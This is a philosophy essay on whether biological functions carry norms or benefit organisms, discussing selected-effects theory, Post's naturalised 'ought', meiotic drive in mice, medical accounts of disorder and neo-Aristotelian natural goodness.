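The simplest reply to Bedau is to accept that defects in crystals have functions, and so deny his premise that nothing on a lifeless planet is for anything. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, accepts functions in minerals and even slight goal-directedness in marbles. On the theory he defends, things have goals when a larger field guides them, as a chemical gradient guides a bacterium towards food. Gravity guides a marble in a bowl, but the marble can stray so little that it only just counts as having a goal. Babcock thinks falling rocks seem to have no goals mainly because we understand gravity so well. If we discovered a law that let us predict almost perfectly how bacteria seek food, they would seem less purposeful to us, even though their behaviour would be the same.

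The drawback of this reply is that it implies functions exist almost everywhere. Babcock accepts, for instance, that hardness is functional for the rocks that outlast softer ones on a beach. He reports Garson's objection that a term can change so much that we are no longer discussing the same topic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar criticism, that the field theory is too permissive to make sense of purposes in biology. But the reply fits the view that functional norms are merely descriptive, because if a defect in a crystal can malfunction, a malfunction need not be bad for anything.

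Other selected-effects theorists agree that crystals have no functions but deny Bedau's first premise, that their theory implies they do. Dussault (2023), in *Do Clay Crystals and Rocks Have Functions?*, describes two ways to deny it, the first of which is to say that crystals don't form the right sort of population. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, limits functions to populations whose members affect each other's chances of lasting or reproducing, and he thinks that rocks on a beach hardly do so. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, defends Millikan's requirement that only reproduced things have functions, which also excludes the rocks. But Bedau's crystals do reproduce, and if they grow in the same pool, they presumably compete for the same dissolved minerals, so neither restriction seems to exclude them.

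Dussault prefers the second way, requiring that selection favoured a thing for contributing to a complexly organised system. He calls this the service response. A part can serve a system in this sense, by contributing to its operation, without anything being good for the system. Bedau's examples don't refute this proposal, because selection did not produce his complicated pendulums, and his crystals, which do undergo selection, are simple. He would need a lifeless thing in which selection had built up many parts that kept the whole going, although nothing was good or bad for it. It is hard to imagine such a thing that many people wouldn't call alive. The difficulty for Dussault is saying how much organisation is enough, and of what kind, without mentioning what is good for the system.

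A more direct restriction is that only parts of living things have functions. Neander's definition already includes this restriction, and Nguyen agrees that it would exclude the crystals. But we can then ask why life should make this difference. Bedau's answer is that living things have interests. Neander can reply that she is analysing a concept that biologists use, and biologists study organisms, but this doesn't explain why the concept has that limit. The restriction also excludes the crystals only if they aren't alive, and according to Nguyen, Bedau himself later defended an account of life on which they are.

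Millikan has a quicker reply, because she regards her definition as theoretical and so not bound to match what people are inclined to say. She can deny that our reluctance to attribute functions to crystals is good evidence that they have none. Amundson and Lauder, in *Function Without Purpose*, describe the selected-effects view as identifying a trait's function with its "evolutionary purpose". If that identification is a discovery, it may well have surprising consequences. Neander can't make this reply so easily, because she is analysing an existing concept.

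Nguyen objects that on a definition of this kind many ordinary beliefs about functions would be false, and that philosophers who want to replace the ordinary notion should say so. They can do that and keep the theory, but they can then conclude less about norms. If Millikan's notion replaces the ordinary one, the absence of values from her definition doesn't show that there are none in the ordinary thought that a heart is supposed to pump. There may also be no single ordinary notion to replace. People who ask what a backsplash is for, what a rabbit is digging for and what a heart is for may want different kinds of explanation.

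### Our interest in survival

A last reply is that the relevant difference between hearts and the defects in crystals is our interest in their effects, not goodness. People care about survival, so they pay attention to whatever helps living things survive, but nobody minds whether a crystal splits. On this view, functions seem to involve something good only because we are interested in the results. In a review of *Functions*, Davies (2014) similarly wants to explain away functional norms in general by appealing to our expectations.

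Bedau criticises a stronger view, that human interest gives systems their goals. On that view, no system would have goals if there were no humans, and forms of life that nobody ever discovers would have none. A marble would also acquire a goal as soon as someone cared where it came to rest. These objections don't apply to selected-effects theorists, who can say that selection gives a heart its function and that our interest only makes the function seem to involve something good.

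The parasite that causes sleeping sickness is harder to explain in this way. Few people want it to survive, but people who know how its changing coat works readily say that the coat is for escaping the immune system. Perhaps we first learn to think about functions in our own case and then extend the habit to creatures we dislike. Bedau explains it more simply by saying that escaping is good for the parasite.

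But Bedau's explanation raises the problem of the man hanging from the pole. Saving the man was good for him and helped keep the current flowing, but it was not what the current was for. Backsplashes are different because manufacturers respond to what is good for cooks. Natural selection doesn't respond to what is good for parasites in that way. The coat spread because parasites that had it left more descendants, and whether it was good for them seems to make no difference to how fast it spread. So unless being good for the parasite is the same as some natural fact about it, such as being better able to survive and reproduce, the coat's goodness for the parasite doesn't help explain why the coat exists. By Wright's standard, the coat would then be no more for escaping the immune system than the current is for saving the man.

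## Whether a functional "ought" can be identical with a natural fact

If we say that being good for a parasite is the same as some natural fact about it, we have to explain how a value could be a natural fact. Equating an "ought" with a natural fact raises the same problem. Neander avoids it by placing functional norms on the "is" side of the divide between "is" and "ought". The philosopher John Post addresses it directly in an unpublished paper, *From Is to Ought* (2000), arguing that a heart really ought to pump blood, regardless of what anyone values, and that this "ought" is equivalent to a fact about natural selection.

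### Hume, Moore and Mackie

Hume noticed that writers on morality would discuss what is the case, such as whether God exists, and then suddenly start saying what ought to be the case. He thought they owed their readers an explanation of how they got from one to the other. Philosophers usually take his point to be that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what ought to be. Strictly speaking, there are exceptions, such as one Turp adapts from Arthur Prior: London is the capital of England, so either London is the capital of England or one ought to kill the infidel. The argument is valid, but it would be just as valid with anything else after the "or", so it doesn't establish what anyone ought to do. For functions, Hume's point is that "this heart ought to pump" doesn't follow by logic alone from "selection favoured hearts for pumping".

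Moore argued that goodness is not a natural property because, whichever natural property we choose, it remains an open question whether something that has it is good. As Howard and Laskowski (2021) explain in *The World is Not Enough*, anyone who understands the question "Bill is a bachelor, but is he an unmarried man?" already knows the answer. But we can know that an act will produce the greatest happiness and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Similarly, someone can accept the whole story of how hearts evolved and still ask whether a heart ought to pump.

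Mackie's argument from queerness is that objective values would be too strange to exist. They would have to make certain things worth pursuing regardless of what anyone wanted, and it is hard to see how ordinary facts could give rise to such values, or how we could detect them. Mackie found it simpler to suppose that people project their own attitudes onto the world. Post takes the argument to cover functions too, since Mackie held that even "a good hygrometer" refers to somebody's interests.

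### Hot coffee and black moths

Post points out that physicists would have met similar obstacles if they had tried to deduce temperature from the motion of molecules. We can't deduce that a cup of coffee is hot from the average kinetic energy, or energy of motion, of its molecules alone, because the laws of mechanics include no term for heat. Someone who knows how fast the molecules are moving, but has never heard of the molecular theory of heat, can sensibly ask whether the coffee is hot. Physicists proposed that the temperature of a liquid, in standard conditions, is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. They judged this proposal by what the resulting theory explained and predicted, rather than by deducing it from mechanics or analysing the word "temperature".

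Post proposes the selected-effects theory in the same spirit. On this theory, a trait that evolved by natural selection is for an effect if and only if selection favoured it for that effect. The black colour of peppered moths, for example, is for camouflage, because camouflage helped the black moths spread in sooty surroundings. Post treats "what it is for", "what it is supposed to do" and "what it ought to do" as equivalent here, though he adds that he means "ought" in a "suitably weak sense".

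Strictly, Post's principle states an equivalence rather than an identity between two properties, because being for camouflage is a property of the moth's colour, while being the effect that selection favoured is a property of the camouflage. Post compares the principle to the statement that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, which defines the truth of a sentence by talking about snow. We could try to restore the identity by saying that the colour has the property of descending from colours that selection favoured for camouflage, but Post doubts that every such phrase picks out a genuine property. He claims only that the two sides of his principle are either both true or both false wherever our laws of physics hold and the conditions for natural selection are in place. The difference matters little for the dispute about norms, because critics who think that the history of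 selection leaves out the "ought" will object to an equivalence as much as to an identity.

Post respects Hume's point by deriving "this heart ought to pump" from the history of selection together with his principle, just as a physicist derives the temperature of coffee from the motion of its molecules together with the theory of heat. But Hume also wanted a reason for moving from "is" to "ought", and the principle is itself such a move. Post's reason for accepting it has to be that it belongs to a successful theory.

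He has a more complete answer to Moore. Two concepts can apply to one thing without our knowing it. For example, "this is H2O, but is it water?" was once an open question. In *What Normativity Cannot Be*, Bedke (2020) explains that an open question shows at most that our concepts don't establish an identity, not that they rule it out.

Derek Parfit believed that our concepts rule out such an identity. Heat could have turned out to be a substance or the energy of molecules, but not a shade of blue or a medieval king. Parfit thought that normative properties likewise could not turn out to be natural ones. Howard and Laskowski defend a version of this objection. They argue that if "rightness" got its meaning as names do, by standing for something in the world, we would have to investigate the world to find out that rightness is not a yellow rose. But Post doesn't rely on that theory of meaning.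 Bedke accepts that our concepts exclude some identities, such as justice being the number 4, but he sees no reason to think that they exclude every natural property. Post's proposal therefore isn't absurd, though this doesn't show that it is true.

Post replies to Mackie that the "ought" is no more mysterious than the history of selection. If the two are equivalent, nobody has to explain why they go together, and biologists can find out what a trait ought to do by studying its past, without a special sense for detecting values. In an example Post borrows from Millikan, a male hoverfly has to turn through a certain angle to intercept a passing female. The angle depends on where her image falls on his retina and how fast it is moving. Biologists worked out the formula and found that the flies conform to it. A fly has no idea of this rule, and we wouldn't find it written in his head. But his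 ancestors caught females by conforming to it, so on Post's account he ought to conform to it too.

### What the "ought" explains

People could measure temperature long before they knew about molecules, and they knew that other things vary with it. For example, heating air in a sealed container raises its pressure. The molecular theory explains this, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. So when physicists identified temperature with molecular motion, they could explain facts about temperature that they had established without the theory.

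Post argues that functions explain things too. He says the moth's black colour exists because it is for camouflage, and that someone who knows what a heart is for can predict how it will affect the rest of the body, provided it is working as selection designed it to. But the first explanation is shorthand for one about how black moths escaped being eaten, and the finches that Christie and colleagues discuss suggest that explanations of this kind are often incomplete. The prediction about the heart assumes that the heart is doing what it is supposed to do, so the fact that it is supposed to do this can't explain why it does.

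If two descriptions apply to the same thing, we can explain its effects using either of them. For example, we can explain air pressure in terms of temperature or talk only about molecules. So it would be unfair to object that we could leave "ought" out of these explanations without loss. A fairer test is whether people already knew of anything that depended on what organs ought to do, as they knew that air pressure depends on temperature.

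The best candidate for an observed effect of a functional "ought" is that organs are well suited to certain tasks. Long before Darwin, people knew that the valves of the heart let blood through in only one direction, and many concluded that someone had designed the heart for pumping. Selection explains well why hearts have such valves, so the analogy with temperature works for part of what people meant when they said that hearts are for pumping. But that part concerns how good hearts are at pumping. People had not observed a further effect, produced by the fact that hearts ought to pump, that also needed explaining.

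A defender of Post might say that doctors observe a functional "ought" whenever they see that something is wrong with a stopped heart. Gilbert Harman, who commented on an earlier version of Post's paper at a conference, doubted a similar claim about morality. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) summarises his argument. If you see hoodlums burning a cat and think "that's wrong", your belief that cruelty to animals is wrong is enough to explain your thought, whether or not the cruelty really is wrong. But when a physicist sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber, the best explanation requires facts about the physical world.

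The doctor is like the physicist in one way, because the fact that the heart isn't pumping partly explains her judgement. The fact that hearts evolved to pump may also be part of the explanation, since it helps to account for what doctors have learned to expect of hearts. But the explanation needs to include the claim that the heart ought to pump only if this is the same fact as the one about evolution, as Post thinks it is. He can therefore say that the "ought" explains everything that selection history explains, but for the same reason it explains nothing more. These explanations are evidence that hearts evolved in a certain way, which his critics already accept, but they don't help to decide whether that history amounts to an "ought".

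In *Naturalism and Normativity*, Morgan (2006) raises a related objection to moral naturalists, who hold that moral properties are real because they help explain what we observe. He thinks parallel arguments would prove too much, so even a property with this explanatory role may not be a moral value.

### Whether "ought" is like "mass"

Critics can therefore say that Post has found a descriptive norm and merely kept the name "ought". Post discusses a version of this charge by Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, who say that anything normative must be "to be pursued" and that equating a norm with a natural fact leaves this out. Post replies that pumping is to be pursued by the heart, meaning that the heart is supposed to pump, and that this too is equivalent to a fact about selection. But hearts don't pursue anything, and Horgan and Timmons could say that he has redefined "to be pursued" as well.

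Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, raises a similar objection to philosophers who try to derive reasons for action from functions. He calls judgements like "this is a bad knife" "teleology masquerading as normativity", because even a knife-maker doesn't necessarily have a reason to use steel instead of cotton. He is willing to let others call such judgements normative, provided they don't expect them to support real criticism of anyone.

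Post replies that scientific words often survive large changes in what people believe about the things they name. Classical physicists thought that mass is conserved in every interaction. Einstein's theory implies that it isn't, so someone could have complained that he was no longer talking about mass. But physicists still measured mass in kilograms, and it still determined how strongly gravity acts on a body and how hard the body is to accelerate. Enough remained the same to justify keeping the word. Similarly, most of Darwin's contemporaries thought that an adaptation had to have a designer, but Darwin kept the word without assuming a designer. Post says that if what a heart is for doesn't quite match the ordinary concept, the mismatch counts against the concept.

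This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a word must always keep its original meaning, but scientists do drop some old words. When physicists gave up the idea that heat is a fluid, which they had called caloric, they kept talking about heat but stopped saying that caloric exists, because being a fluid was too central to what they had meant by "caloric". So we need to know how much of the ordinary "ought" remains in Post's version.

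A heart can fail to do what it ought to do, and what it ought to do doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. Post also thinks his "ought" guides action, in the sense that it implies a rule. A newly hatched chick has a mechanism whose function is to imprint it on its mother, so the chick ought to imprint on her, which implies the rule "Imprint on Mom". But a visitor can know all the rules of Jacob's treehouse without having any reason to obey them.

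An example that Post adapts from Millikan shows how much his "ought" leaves out. Rats have mechanisms that are for making them avoid whatever they ate just before falling ill. Post imagines a rat that falls ill after eating Silly Putty, a toy that no ancestral rat encountered. He says that this rat ought not to eat Silly Putty, "meaning simply" that it has mechanisms that are for preventing it from doing so. Suppose that another rat eats some cheese, falls ill from an unrelated infection, and soon has nothing but cheese to eat. Its mechanisms are for making it avoid cheese, so in Post's sense it ought not to eat the cheese, even if it starves as a result. Post can accept this because he has said that his "ought" is weak, but anyone who wanted to know what would be best for the rat would ignore it.

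Post can reply to Papineau, who denies that biological design implies any "ought", that it implies one in Post's weak sense. Post doesn't think most competent speakers are qualified to judge whether that sense deserves the word. He imagines a planet where a super-scientist created all living things 6,000 years ago, together with fossils that make them seem to have evolved. People there also say that certain traits are "for" certain effects. Post claims that their word refers to what the super-scientist intended, while ours refers to the effects of selection. He admits that most English speakers might disagree, but thinks only people who have mastered the new theory should count, since a poll of classical physicists might have gone against Einstein.

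Post is right that a poll could not have refuted Einstein. But classical physicists could weigh and push objects and check that what Einstein called mass still behaved in most of the ways they expected mass to. People who doubt that selection creates an "ought" usually expect an "ought" to give someone a reason, or at least to recommend something, and Post's version does neither. So it is more reasonable to conclude that he has described a real standard, as objective as temperature, than that he has found in nature the kind of "ought" Hume and Mackie had in mind.

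### Guppies, cuckoos and people

Post comes closest to morality when he discusses guppies. When a large fish approaches a school of guppies, some of them swim out to see whether it is a predator. If it is, the scouts are likely to be eaten unless enough of them stay together and confuse it by scattering. Scouts follow a strategy called tit for tat. A scout keeps up with another guppy on their first trip together, and on each later trip it does whatever the other guppy did the time before. If selection favoured mechanisms in guppies for producing this behaviour, then on Post's account guppies ought to follow the strategy. He calls it a primitive moral rule because it overrides self-interest where self-interest would harm others, and applies equally to all guppies that are alike in the relevant ways.

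It is doubtful that the rule overrides self-interest, since Post also says that tit for tat improves each scout's chances of surviving and reproducing in the long run. At most, it overrides what would be safest for the guppy at that moment. Selection doesn't make the rule moral either. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, presumably because selection favoured its ancestors for doing the same. On Post's account, the cuckoo ought to push the eggs out in the same sense in which the guppy ought to keep up. Selection supports both rules equally. The cuckoo's rule fails Post's conditions for a moral rule, but those conditions come from what people already think morality is for.

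Post himself says that we can't infer human moral principles from biological norms, or even infer from the existence of objective norms in biology that human morality is objective. He discusses Philip Kitcher's explanation of how our ancestors on the savannah could have evolved to treat others as themselves unless they had reason to think the others would not do the same. Post thinks that if this happened, those ancestors had a primitive moral obligation to behave that way, but that we would need further, very disputable assumptions to conclude that we have it too. He suggests that philosophers could instead apply his method directly to morality. For instance, they could propose that what people morally ought to do is whatever produces the greatest happiness, and then see how well the resulting theory succeeds. Natural selection might play no part in such a theory.

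Casebeer (2001), in *Natural Ethical Facts*, takes a bolder position and treats morality itself as a matter of proper function. Harms (2000), in *Adaptation and moral realism*, argues that anyone who believes morality is an adaptation should accept that there are objective moral truths, though they would be objective only relative to a species' evolutionary history. On this view, if cuckoos had evolved a moral language, it might have been true in that language that a chick should push the other eggs out of the nest. But it is hard to see why this would matter to anyone deciding whether to rescue the eggs.

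In a later published paper, Post (2006), in *Naturalism, Reduction and Normativity*, again says that no moral claim follows from his account. He relies there on a model of scientific reduction that he takes from Papineau, who would reject the use he makes of it. But he thinks that biological norms may still teach us something about what kind of claims moral claims are. Some philosophers hold that moral claims express attitudes and don't state facts at all. Post's argument against them goes roughly like this:

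1. If moral claims don't state facts, then no normative claims do.
2. "The heart is for pumping blood, and defective if it doesn't" is a normative claim, and it states a fact.
3. So moral claims state facts too.

The conclusion is only that moral claims are the kind of claims that can be true or false. Mackie could accept it, since he thought people who make moral claims are trying to state objective facts, although he also thought there are no such facts. Philosophers who think moral claims express attitudes can reply that the claim about the heart is normative only in the sense that a statistical average is a norm. They have no reason to accept the first premise in that sense of "normative", because they never denied that people state facts when they talk about averages.

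## Whether performing a function is good for the organism

Even if "this heart ought to pump" states only a fact about selection, pumping might still always benefit the animal whose heart it is. The standard set by selection would then be a reliable guide to the animal's welfare, much as a thermometer is a guide to whether a child is ill. For that to be so, the following claim would have to be true:

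If a trait has the function of doing F, then doing F is good for the organism that has the trait.

The claim that performing a function is good for the organism is a bridge claim: it links a statement about function to one about welfare. In Nguyen's version, performing the function need only be good for the organism in one respect. The claim seems obvious for hearts, kidneys and eyes, but it needs a qualification, since a polar bear's fur still performs its function of retaining heat when the bear is dying of heat stroke at the equator. A defender can limit the claim to conditions like those in which the trait evolved.

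### What selection favours

FitzPatrick, whose *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000) examined what it means to attribute functions and natural ends to living things, summarises his case against a welfare-based view of functions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*. He thinks that we can distinguish functions from useful accidents only by asking which effects played a part in a trait's selection. A trait spreads when the genes that produce it leave more copies of themselves than rival genes do. Often they do so by keeping the animal healthy, but when they can do so without keeping it healthy, its health makes no difference to whether the trait spreads.

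FitzPatrick concludes that organisms are organised to pass on their genes, and to flourish only where that helps them do so. He adds that if a benevolent designer had made us to flourish, we might have been able to learn what is good for us by studying what our parts are for.

This argument shows that a trait can perform its function without benefiting the organism, and this seems to happen in some animals. Male redback spiders often somersault onto the female's fangs while mating. If the female begins to eat the male, mating lasts longer and he fertilises more of her eggs. If selection favoured the somersault for that reason, its function is to prolong mating by offering her a meal, even though being eaten does not seem good for the male.

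Nguyen could treat the somersault as he treats the animals that die from their own stress hormones, and say that it is good for the spider in one respect because it helps him reproduce. But the spider will be dead before his young hatch, and nothing suggests that he cares about having any. If having young is good for him only because selection favours it, the bridge claim is no longer about welfare in the ordinary sense.

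A worker honeybee doesn't even gain offspring by stinging. When she stings a mammal, her barbed sting usually stays in its skin and she dies. Workers rarely reproduce, so the sting can't have spread mainly by helping them have their own young. It spread because it protected the colony, especially the queen, who passes on many of the same genes.

With people, we know more about what makes a life go well or badly. Garson mentions the possibility that male jealousy has the function of making men wary of raising other men's children. Suppose it does, and that a man who has never wanted children lies awake wondering where his wife is. He questions her friends, reads her messages and eventually ruins a marriage they both valued. His jealousy performs its function, since it makes him wary as it made his ancestors wary, but it only harms him.

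A defender could say that this man is too jealous, so his jealousy is malfunctioning. That may be true of some jealous men, but there is no reason to expect the amount of jealousy that left the most descendants to be the amount that makes for a happy life.

### A gene that spreads at its carriers' expense

The somersault and the sting kill the animals that perform them, but they help those animals or their relatives reproduce. Some genes spread without providing even that benefit. An animal with two different versions of a gene normally passes each version to about half of its offspring. A driving gene gets into more than half, so it can spread even if it reduces the number of offspring its carriers have.

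One of the best understood examples is the t-haplotype of house mice, a block of linked genes that makes up about a third of one chromosome. Winkler and Lindholm (2022), in *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice*, describe how biologists think it works. In a male with one copy, half of the developing sperm carry the t-haplotype and the other half carry the ordinary version of the chromosome. The t-haplotype produces a "poison" that reaches all the sperm and an "antidote" that protects only those carrying the t-haplotype. The unprotected sperm swim badly, so sperm with the t-haplotype fertilise nearly all the eggs.

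Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013), in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, measured how often pups inherited the t-haplotype in mice descended from a wild population in a Swiss farm building. 89.7% of 175 pups inherited it when only the father was a carrier, compared with 51.8% of 203 pups when only the mother was, which is close to the normal 50%.

When both parents carried the t-haplotype, no pup was born with two copies of it, because embryos with two copies die in the womb. If the father passes it on 90% of the time and the mother half the time, about 45% of their embryos should have two copies. The researchers counted the scars that embryos leave in the mother's womb, which show whether each embryo survived. Pairs of carriers conceived about as many embryos as other pairs, but their litters were about 40% smaller at birth, with roughly four pups instead of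 seven.

Male carriers also do badly when a female mates with more than one male. If half of a carrier's sperm were useless and the rest were normal, he should father a third of the pups when competing with one non-carrier. Winkler and Lindholm report that carriers fathered only 13% and 24% of the pups in earlier experiments. To find out why, they compared sperm from 34 carriers and 46 non-carriers. Even the fastest quarter of the carriers' sperm swam more slowly and less straight than the fastest quarter of the non-carriers' sperm. They conclude that the poison does lasting damage to all of a carrier's sperm, including those with the antidote.

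The t-haplotype meets Millikan's three conditions. Earlier copies disabled rival sperm, other chromosomes lacked the genes for doing so, and this difference helps to explain why the t-haplotype still exists. So disabling rival sperm is a function of its poison. But the mouse that carries the t-haplotype also produces the rival sperm, and he gains nothing when they stop swimming properly.

Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011), in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, followed the same wild population for five and a half years and found that female carriers lived longer than other females, so carriers don't necessarily lead miserable lives. Embryos with two copies die, but a living carrier mainly loses offspring. The bridge claim fails if performing a function does the organism no good, whether or not it makes the organism suffer. The females' longer lives don't support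 the claim either, because the poison acts on sperm, which females don't produce.

Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) report in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* that up to about 30% of the mice in a population carry the t-haplotype. They also describe driving genes in maize, fruit flies and fungi, and argue that such genes are much more common than biologists used to think.

### Restricting the claim or redefining the good

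A defender of the bridge claim can deny that disabling sperm is a function. Peter Godfrey-Smith drew this conclusion from a driving gene in fruit flies, which Buller (1998) describes in *Etiological Theories of Function*. The gene is present in 95% to 99% of a carrier male's working sperm, and males with two copies are sterile or die young. Godfrey-Smith observed that biologists don't attribute functions to such subversive genes. He therefore held that a trait has a function only if it is part of a larger system and selection favoured it for contributing to that system's fitness. Buller thinks that Millikan and Neander probably meant something like this. Neander's definition refers to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, so it already excludes the t-haplotype's poison.

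This restriction rules out functions that some philosophers and biologists take seriously. Garson (2022), in *Do Transposable Elements Have Functions of Their Very Own*, discusses stretches of DNA that move within an animal's genome. Two families of them, R1 and R2, insert themselves into the same gene in insects and related animals. When R1 inserts itself first, it seems to change the shape of the neighbouring DNA in a way that keeps R2 out, and this helps R1 to spread. Garson thinks the evidence suggests but does not establish that parts of some such elements have functions. If they do, the functions serve the element and not the animal.

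R1's effect on its neighbours and the t-haplotype's poison have the same kind of history as the zebra's stripes. A mutated poison that leaves rival sperm unharmed fails to do what earlier copies did, just as the foal's blurred stripes do. A theorist who refuses to call this a malfunction has added a requirement to the standards set by selection, namely that the effect must help the organism. The link between function and benefit comes from that requirement. The defender could instead say that the poison is good for the t-haplotype itself. Philosophers such as John Basl and Ronald Sandler have asked whether things that feel nothing can have interests, but a stretch of DNA seems a poor candidate.

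Because the restriction concerns fitness, it also doesn't save the bridge claim. The spider's somersault and the bee's sting kill the animal, but both contributed to the inclusive fitness of ancestors or their relatives, so both still have functions. The defender must therefore also claim that an organism's biological good simply is its fitness. Buller lists the usual components of fitness as the ability to survive, fertility, fecundity and the ability to find mates. A trait can reduce the ability to survive while raising fitness overall.

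With both steps in place, the bridge claim is true, but only because it now has very little content. It means that traits which spread by raising fitness raise fitness in conditions like those in which they spread, and it leaves open whether the animal is any better off. Imagine two dogs from the same litter. One is sterile and lives in comfort for fourteen years, and the other fathers forty puppies and dies painfully at three. If "biological good" means fitness, the second dog has done far better. A vet could accept that as a technical usage, but she would need another term for what she is trying to protect when she treats a dog.

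Woodford argues against giving reproduction "ultimate" status among an organism's activities, a status that would make reproducing the most important thing an animal could achieve. Foot rejects this status for human beings. Bloomfield (2022), in *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology*, quotes her view that being unable to reproduce is a defect in a human being but that choosing not to have children need not be a defective choice. The demands of a person's work, for example, may be a good reason to give up family life. She explains that "human good is not the same as plant or animal good".

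The weaker claim that performing a function is usually good for the organism is more plausible. Most animals have to stay alive and reasonably healthy for some time to reproduce, so much of what selection favours in them also benefits them. That makes an organ's function useful evidence about an animal's welfare. But we can recognise the spider and the bee as exceptions only because we have some other way of telling what is good for them.

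### Dysfunction and harm in medicine

Medicine may support the bridge claim less than it seems to. People who go to the doctor because something has stopped working are usually worse off for it, but one of the best-known definitions of disorder treats the failure and the harm separately. Jerome Wakefield, who writes mainly about mental disorder, defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. Some mechanism in the person must be failing to do what selection favoured it for, and this failure must harm the person. He takes the first condition to be a matter of biological fact, while the second depends partly on values.

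Someone may be born with one kidney that can't filter blood. That kidney malfunctions by the standard of past selection. The other kidney often grows larger and does the work of both, and some people learn about the problem only when a doctor scans them for another reason. On Wakefield's account, a person who is never harmed by the failure has a dysfunction but no disorder.

There can also be harm without dysfunction. A woman who never went to school may be unable to read. In a modern city this harms her, and could kill her if she misunderstands the label on a medicine. But her eyes and brain may be doing everything that selection favoured them for, since writing is too recent for our brains to have evolved to read it. Wakefield's account therefore gives us no reason to say that she has a disorder.

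Neither case directly refutes the bridge claim, which is about what happens when a trait performs its function, and the kidney doesn't perform its function. But many people who find the bridge claim attractive would also accept that a malfunctioning part is bad for an organism, and the kidney is evidence against that. The woman who can't read shows that we can't infer dysfunction from harm either.

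A defender might say that the harm condition excludes only trivial cases, and that even the idle kidney is slightly bad for its owner because she has no spare. This is a fair point about the kidney, but it is less convincing about a man who has a vasectomy because he wants no more children. His tubes can no longer carry sperm, so by the standard of past selection they have failed completely. But this was the purpose of the operation, and he may be better off in every way that matters to him.

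Christopher Boorse leaves harm out of the definition of disease. Roughly, he thinks a person has a disease when some part of the body contributes less to survival and reproduction than is typical for people of that age and sex. He therefore counts the idle kidney as diseased, even if it never harms anyone. In his early work he reserved the word "illness" for diseases serious enough to be undesirable for the person who has them. Because he judges parts by what they typically do now, not by what selection once favoured, his account has difficulty with the disease that blinds nearly every member of a species.

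As Garson notes, both Boorse and Wakefield make disease depend on dysfunction. They disagree about whether a disease must also be harmful. But neither thinks that an organ's failure to perform its function is enough to show that the patient is worse off.

### Natural goodness

Foot and Michael Thompson think that nature contains a standard of goodness for living things. Moosavi illustrates their view with the roots of an oak in *Natural Goodness without Natural History*. Oaks are heavy and need deep roots to flourish, so deep roots are good in an oak whether or not anybody wants the tree. Foot calls this natural goodness, and argues that justice and kindness are good in human beings in the same way. Geach similarly wrote that "men need virtues as bees need stings". He knew that a bee may die when it stings, but thought that bees still need stings, just as people need courage even though it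 may get someone killed.

Thompson finds the standard in the kind of statement that appears in nature documentaries, such as "the bobcat has four legs". This implies that there is something wrong with a bobcat that has three. It would still be true if most bobcats had lost a leg in accidents, so it doesn't mean that all bobcats, or even most, have four legs. Many other general statements, such as "Minnesota winters are cold", don't imply that there is anything wrong with the exceptions.

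According to Thompson, the statements that set standards describe features that serve one another. The bobcat, for example, hunts at dawn and dusk in order to stalk its prey unseen, and it has sharp eyesight in order to hunt at those times. Moosavi argues that serving must mean more than causing, because the stages in the life of a volcano also cause one another, yet a volcano that never erupts isn't defective. She concludes that the features must contribute to something that is really good in the life of that kind of creature. Natural goodness, like Bedau's account of purposes, therefore includes value from the start.

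Jay Odenbaugh, one of the critics Moosavi mentions, considers what would happen if we tried to get this standard from natural selection instead. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Moral goodness in human beings is a matter of functioning well as a human being.
2. Selected-effects functions are the only functions in nature that set a standard of functioning well.
3. Selection may have favoured some human traits for effects that are morally terrible.
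4. So it may be morally good for people to produce those effects.

Odenbaugh's first example is the hypothesis that rape evolved because it helped some men to have children. He thinks the hypothesis is probably false, and points out that its proponents provide no evidence of the inherited variation that selection would have required. But he also thinks our reasons for condemning rape shouldn't depend on whether the hypothesis is true.

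His second example involves the selection of customs instead of genes. Between 1820 and 1860, in what is now South Sudan, the Nuer took over much of their Dinka neighbours' land. Because the two peoples kept cattle, arranged marriages and organised their families differently, the Nuer could often send twice as many men on a raid as the Dinka. If the Nuer customs spread because they helped to defeat other peoples, then that is the customs' function, and a Nuer tribe that lived peacefully beside the Dinka would have been malfunctioning.

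Foot would reject the second step. In her view, calling a feature an adaptation says something about the history of a species, whereas the feature's function is the part it plays in the lives of the species' current members. The standard comes from the creature's form of life, not from what selection favoured. *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle*, a reply to FitzPatrick, also defends this neo-Aristotelian view against Darwinian objections. Moosavi adds that, for neo-Aristotelians, the human form of life includes practical reason, our ability to think about what to do, so they don't expect biologists to discover what a good human life is by studying how we evolved.

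Free-riding wolves show how the two standards differ. Foot counts a wolf as defective if it eats what the pack has killed but doesn't join the hunt. Yet selection might have favoured free riding in a small minority of wolves, just as Garson thinks it has favoured the few male ruffs that look like females. Such a wolf would be doing what selection favoured in its ancestors but would still be defective by Foot's standard.

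Odenbaugh replies that neo-Aristotelians who say this have given up naturalism. He compares them to vitalists, who believed that living things contain something beyond what science can describe. He thinks Cummins's systemic functions can't help them, because those functions set no standard that a part could fail to meet. He allows that biologists may have to think about forms of life before they can explain how anything evolved, but a way of thinking can be useful, or even unavoidable, without being true.

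The comparison with vitalism seems unfair, since Foot and Thompson don't claim that any special force is at work in oaks or bobcats. But it is reasonable to ask what makes their evaluations true. Moosavi accepts that neo-Aristotelians need to show that at least some of their evaluations of plants and animals are objectively correct, and she says they don't aim to derive the virtues from value-free facts. If so, their view doesn't support the idea that a history of selection is enough to make anything good. The reply that defends them against Odenbaugh's examples also separates natural goodness from selected-effects functions.

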